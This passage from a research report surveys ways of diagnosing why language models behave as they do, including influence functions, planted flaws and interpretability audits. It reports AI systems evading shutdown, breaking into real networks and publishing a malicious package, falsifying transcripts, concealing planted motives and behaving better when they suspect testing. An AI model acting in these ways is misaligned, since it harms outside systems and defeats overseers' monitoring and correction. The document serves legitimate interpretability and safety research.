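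Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared, which narrows down the possible causes. The closer together they are, the more they narrow them. The Olmo 3 study mentioned earlier had a checkpoint about every 70,000 steps on average. If a behaviour is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, the cause could be any of the training data from those 70,000 steps, or any change to the settings. The behaviour may also depend on something the model learned long before.

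A published training history also normally comes from a single seed. Even identically trained models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, according to a 2026 paper with nearly that title, so events in one run may happen in a different order in another. A checkpoint is most useful as the starting point for a new branch of training, provided the developers also released the optimiser's state and the remaining data.

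### Planted flaws

Another approach is to give a model a flaw on purpose. Researchers fine-tune it on examples of the flaw, which takes hours, and keep the original as a control. They then know what caused the behaviour and can test whether a tool finds it. Researchers used this method to make the secret-word models for testing activation oracles and the model that had learned to exploit its reward model. Kaleem went further, using full counterfactual runs to produce models that never learned about 48 invented people, which was practical because the models were tiny.

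Orgad and colleagues consider simplified setups valuable as controlled testbeds but warn that the findings may not transfer to realistic ones. This is a particular concern with planted flaws, because they are added to a finished model through brief training on very similar examples. A flaw that arises naturally may develop over months alongside thousands of other behaviors, and could be harder to find. Planting one trait can also change others. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models to make things up, the models apparently became worse at refusing harmful requests, so a detector built on them might have picked up the weaker refusals.

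A planted flaw is therefore useful for ruling out tools. If a method can't find a flaw that researchers planted, it probably won't find a subtler one. Finding the planted flaw is weaker evidence that the method works, and neither result explains why the developer's chatbot began to flatter users.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one example were missing from the training data, without any retraining:

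change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here *f* is whatever the researcher measures, such as the log probability of a flattering answer, and *n* is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example *z*, and ∇f describes how *f* changes with each weight. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

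The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing *z* upsets this balance by ∇L(z)/n, so the weights move until the gradients cancel again. They move further in directions where the loss curves less, which is why the formula uses the inverse of *H*. Multiplying this change in the weights by ∇f gives the change in behaviour.

A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the weight must fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss for each is half the squared distance. The best weight is the mean, 4, and *H* is 1. For the number 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimated change is a quarter too small because a quarter of the data is gone, but *H* is still computed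 from all of it. This error would be negligible when removing one example out of a million, but not when removing a fifth of the data.

Language models add larger errors:

- **No true minimum.** Developers stop training long before the gradients cancel, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers add a constant to *H* so that they can invert it safely, and the size of this constant affects the answer.
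- **Size.** For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries. Nobody can store that, so practical methods approximate it.
- **Repetition.** If 1,000 documents teach the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing, and each gets an influence near zero. Adding up the 1,000 estimates still gives very little, although removing all the documents would remove the fact.
- **Order.** The formula uses only the finished weights, so a text gets the same score whether the model read it on the first day or the last.

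*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) compared influence-function estimates with the results of actual retraining. In neural networks, the estimates were often a poor match for retraining without a given training example. They better matched the results of continuing to train the finished model while counting the example less and penalising the model for moving far from where it started. An influence function therefore comes closer to predicting the result of a run that branches off late in training than that of a full run without the example.

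This may be good enough for finding training data that might be causing a problem. Orgad and colleagues mention that Koh and Liang used influence functions in 2017 to detect mislabelled examples, which only requires putting the worst examples near the top of a list for a person to read. In the robot-learning project mentioned earlier, the researchers got their good results by training on the selected third of the data, which tests the selection directly. The developer with the flattering chatbot could similarly rank the data by influence, test the top groups in a small model or a few branches, and save the full runs for the group that still seems to cause the flattery.

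### Compute, labour and the choice of experiments

Kaplan, of Anthropic, describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though evidence from the company suggests that it is not the only one. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

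The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Training compute is also not the same as the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing. Allowing for this brings the share due to AI below 50%. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes the work of both people and AI:

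software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37. To double progress without more compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. His argument starts from an incentive, so it is more a reason to examine Anthropic's research compute than a measurement of it.

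Better-chosen experiments can achieve more with the same compute. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant described experiments in words, and the same AI agent coded them and ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. If a model needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier was 2.

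Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have mainly become faster at reaching a given score. None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a structurally new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

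It is unclear how much of this would help someone studying the causes of a behaviour, because the tasks came with a scoring program that usually took less than ten minutes, and few questions about the causes of a model's behaviour do. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this drop was not statistically significant, and the experts they compared the model with had seen their own scores.

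In the invented example, once the developer has decided to compare three conditions with three seeds each, all nine runs are necessary, however clever the person or model that proposed them. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore would not shorten the 540 days to 235. Good judgment saves time earlier, by ruling out weak candidates before anyone starts a full comparison.

An AI that could predict results would save more. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the next experiment's score from the descriptions and scores of earlier ones. Assuming no change from the last score gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs limited the lowest achievable error to about 0.21. So far, the models' error is about halfway between the two. That may be enough to skip experiments with obvious outcomes, but a researcher who needs to know whether the posts caused the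 flattery still has to run the comparison.

Choosing which questions deserve that expense is even harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

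### Would live adjustment speed up study?

Tools that alter a run in progress shorten trials, but LiveTune saved only about a minute per change, which is negligible in a run of 60 days.

Watching a run and ending it early can save much more. Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea midway. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a setup that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. Opus 5.0 then often wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions in advance. It used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Zhang and colleagues, who built Interactive Training, hope that AI agents will eventually watch for signs of trouble such as neurons that have stopped responding. They note that current agents may have seen too few examples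 of such interventions to intervene reliably.

Live adjustment alone can't show which change mattered. If the developer lowers the learning rate in week two, changes the data mixture in week four and removes the forum posts in week six, and the finished model flatters less, any one of the three changes could be responsible, or two of them together. Separating their effects completely requires testing all eight combinations, which takes 24 runs with three seeds each. If the effects add up, as they mostly did for Patel and Han, four conditions and 12 runs would be enough. OpenAI Five had far too many operations for this kind of analysis.

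The timing of changes can also make them seem to work when they don't. People intervene when something looks wrong, and it often improves without help. Narrow loss spikes usually do, so an engineer who lowers the learning rate at the top of one will nearly always see the loss fall. To find out whether the change helped, the engineer would have to run a second branch with the old learning rate, which doubles the computing for as long as the comparison lasts.

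## Investigations that combined observation and intervention

An investigation usually starts with something odd in a model's output. Researchers look inside the model for a possible cause, change something to test it, and then ideally repair the fault. Few published cases include all these steps. Internal tools have helped mostly in the early steps, by suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

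### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the user had mentioned vodka, so someone reading only the text might have thought the word caused the switch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the conversation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up. They suggested that the model had taken small, misleading cues as signs that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then examined five conversations that had each switched to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. They named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, while counts for other foreign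 languages stayed near zero. If the NLA had been mentioning foreign languages at random, it would have named the wrong ones too.

They also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This confirms that the switch did not depend on the word "vodka", but the test changed the prompt rather than the model's supposed belief about the user. A more direct test would remove the "Russian" direction from the activations and check whether the model answers in English.

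Because the references appeared so early and so persistently, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated Russian prompts into English for fine-tuning but left the answers in Russian, a model trained on these pairs would learn to look for traces of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

The published account does not report whether Anthropic corrected or removed the faulty pairs, or whether the switching then stopped. Only early versions are known to have switched, which is consistent with Anthropic having fixed the data, but later training could also have stopped it. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls the data the cause. To confirm this, Anthropic could fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the faulty pairs and one without.

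The NLA helped by suggesting the hypothesis. A simple program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its answer would have found the same faulty data, but only if somebody had thought to look for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that an activation oracle would have helped as much, because nobody would have known to ask it whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

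### A calculator that gave the wrong answer

The same audit turned up a case that looked like dishonesty. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

The output alone doesn't show why, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later drew on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

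They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92, so two different methods gave the same result about where the answer came from. The graph supports the conclusion about deception much less strongly, and that conclusion rests mainly on the timing of a few phrases in the NLA's descriptions.

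### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Developers test how a model behaves by putting it in invented situations, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may reveal little about what it would do in real use.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, its researchers recorded activations for one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, then used the difference to steer the model away from the idea that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that the rate then rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not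 work better than this simple vector.

Here the internal tool not only explained an output but also brought out behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The rate in real use could be higher than 8%, because steering suppressed the suspicion only partly. It could also be lower. When a model treats a situation as a test, it probably also becomes more careful and pays more attention to rules. If the vector contains some of that caution, subtracting it also makes the model less careful, and the steering itself would then cause some of the misbehaviour.

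Steering with a random vector of the same length can show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it can't show whether the original vector reduced the model's suspicion that it was being tested or its general caution. A better check is to make the test more realistic and leave the activations alone. If the unsteered model then misbehaves about as often as the steered one did, the steered result becomes much more believable.

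Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried both approaches on Opus 4.6, but measured the model's awareness of being tested rather than its misconduct. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although it never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

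These percentages are more useful for comparison than as absolute rates. With 50 descriptions per transcript, an error rate of 0.1% per description would lead the method to wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. It can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the short passage where the model mentioned it.

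The steering vectors came from a prompt that mentioned testing and a matched one that did not. The researchers added them at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the NLA's count and steering away lowered it. This evidence is partly circular, because the NLA reads the activations that the steering changes, and it could detect the added vector even if the vector had no effect on the model's behaviour. The model's own text provides stronger evidence. In the three alignment tests where the unsteered model showed noticeable awareness, its written suspicion of being tested also declined steadily as the researchers steered it further away from awareness.

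For the other approach, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. One chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Awareness, as measured by the NLA, stayed the same or fell in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

A smaller experiment more clearly distinguishes a change in a model's belief from the other effects of steering. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's descriptions at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and made a steering vector from the difference. Adding it at that token made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector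 did, and every answer was still a number. The edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so the vector probably changed what the model represented about the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Looking for a planted motive

In real audits, nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to measure how often internal tools find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which other researchers had planted a motive. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The biases included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the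 model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. In an earlier exercise, three of four human teams had uncovered the motive with techniques that included sparse autoencoders and attempts to provoke the behaviour.

This time the investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, depending on the condition, read its sparse autoencoder features or NLA descriptions, or search its training data. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the strange habits.

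Without the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The NLA helped agents see what the model's habits had in common, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found, since those were visible in the model's answers.

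The NLA did not help agents that could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in data from the later stages, and the NLA did help them. An NLA therefore seems most useful to an auditor who lacks the relevant data or is looking for the cause in the wrong place.

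A single audit still failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at a 13% success rate would give a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with about 26% at a 3% rate. But the auditor would then need some way to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

The researchers also used earlier work to choose the NLA's layer, training it just before the middle of the model, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Auditors looking for an unknown flaw couldn't choose the layer this way. The scoring may have helped too, because the researchers had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals. The rule was reasonable, since earlier rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured agents that had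 some. The benchmark also stops at diagnosis, so it doesn't test whether finding the motive helps anyone remove it.

### Internal evidence in the cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed the package.

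Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as an explanation for the incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote, and instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Most of the evidence for this change came from the model's text. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

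Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When the edits added clearer signs of a real system shortly before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of continuations acknowledging that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and 22% of those continuations still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

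Internal measurements addressed the narrower question of whether the model doubted its own statements. Anthropic found 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), an NLA description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The template lens, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, gave a similar hint. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

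Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA produces such descriptions when a model really is in a simulation. The descriptions may also reflect inferences made by the verbaliser, the part of the NLA that writes them. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the evidence as real when given it out of context. A verbaliser that receives one activation, without the long history that had biased the original model, might do the same. Its description would then reflect what the evidence implied rather than what Mythos 5 had privately concluded.

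Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless (4%), the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may simply summarise the text, because the model was in fact writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

In another incident, an unreleased research model had broken into other companies' systems. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not attack real targets but continued anyway, and 10 of these answers had a similar signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped. If the comparison used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, this absence is weak evidence of a difference, because a rate of 10 in 210 would produce fewer than one signal on average in 15 answers.

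The internal evidence therefore added some support to a conclusion the behavioural experiments had already made likely. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It did not find a single root cause. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Additional alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both results concern behaviour and did not require reading activations.

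Even so, internal tools for such cases are worth developing further. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the incident because the model's arguments led them to treat everything as simulated.

Investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, also in July 2026, had even less to work with. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

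A word search can't rule out unpublished work at OpenAI, but Henry makes a fair point that a model can seem unreadable because nobody read its internal states. Recovering the activations later from the saved text requires access to the model, and if an agent has altered the transcript, the recovered activations would match the false version. To investigate an incident like this one, the developer would have to record at least some internal measurements while the agents are running.

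### What interpretability is for

These cases bear on a dispute among interpretability researchers over how to judge their own work. Orgad and colleagues propose judging it by the actions it makes possible. They call work actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how strong the evidence is that the action is useful.

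By this standard, the language-switching case pointed to a very specific action, correcting the faulty data, but it is unclear from the published account whether anyone took it. The Sonnet 4.5 case has a precise method and a measured effect, though the doubts about what the vector removed still apply. It is hard to name a decision in the September assessment that depended on the NLA readings.

Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of practical results partly on incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Researchers in other areas of machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no agreed measure of success. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and to check whether the methods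 damage a model's other abilities. They do not think every project needs an immediate use. For instance, exploratory work that recommended no action produced the idea that MLPs store facts as keys and values, which later helped to inspire methods for editing facts.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of almost completely reverse-engineering a model and began choosing problems that matter for safety and that researchers can test on current models. Nanda, who leads the team, uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as a main example, because subtracting one vector worked where years of more ambitious research had produced nothing useful. Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

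The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to this decision. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without learning whether better reconstruction was useful. When it switched to practical tasks, simple probes and steering vectors worked better than sparse autoencoders for concepts the researchers already had in mind. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but they did not reliably help even with that in the auditing benchmark, where they had been trained only on generic text.

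DeepMind's researchers also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown had confused it. After they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied.

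That approach depends on a model's written reasoning revealing the cause, and it is becoming less certain that it will. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason why Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to understand models completely. The team now concentrates on work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

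Critics worry that this will leave the field with tools nobody understands. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that a verbaliser can fabricate the thoughts a researcher wants to monitor, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. One commenter on the DeepMind post added that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which can still reduce the risks considerably.

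The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team expects researchers to do more of it than is useful because they enjoy it. It compromises by letting them explore for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then asking for a concrete test of what they found. This limit may be too short for some questions. The team also made its decision before Goodfire's researchers reported in late 2026 that single neurons are much more readable than most of the field had assumed, which makes detailed reverse-engineering look somewhat less hopeless.

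The investigations give some support to both sides. Finding the mistranslated training data did not require a full account of how Opus 4.6 processes language. But Anthropic could not tell whether Mythos 5 doubted its own claims, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a verbaliser's output describe what is in an activation and which are conclusions the verbaliser has added. To settle that, researchers would need models whose internal states they know by some other means, or a much better understanding of how the verbaliser works, rather than more audits with the same tool.
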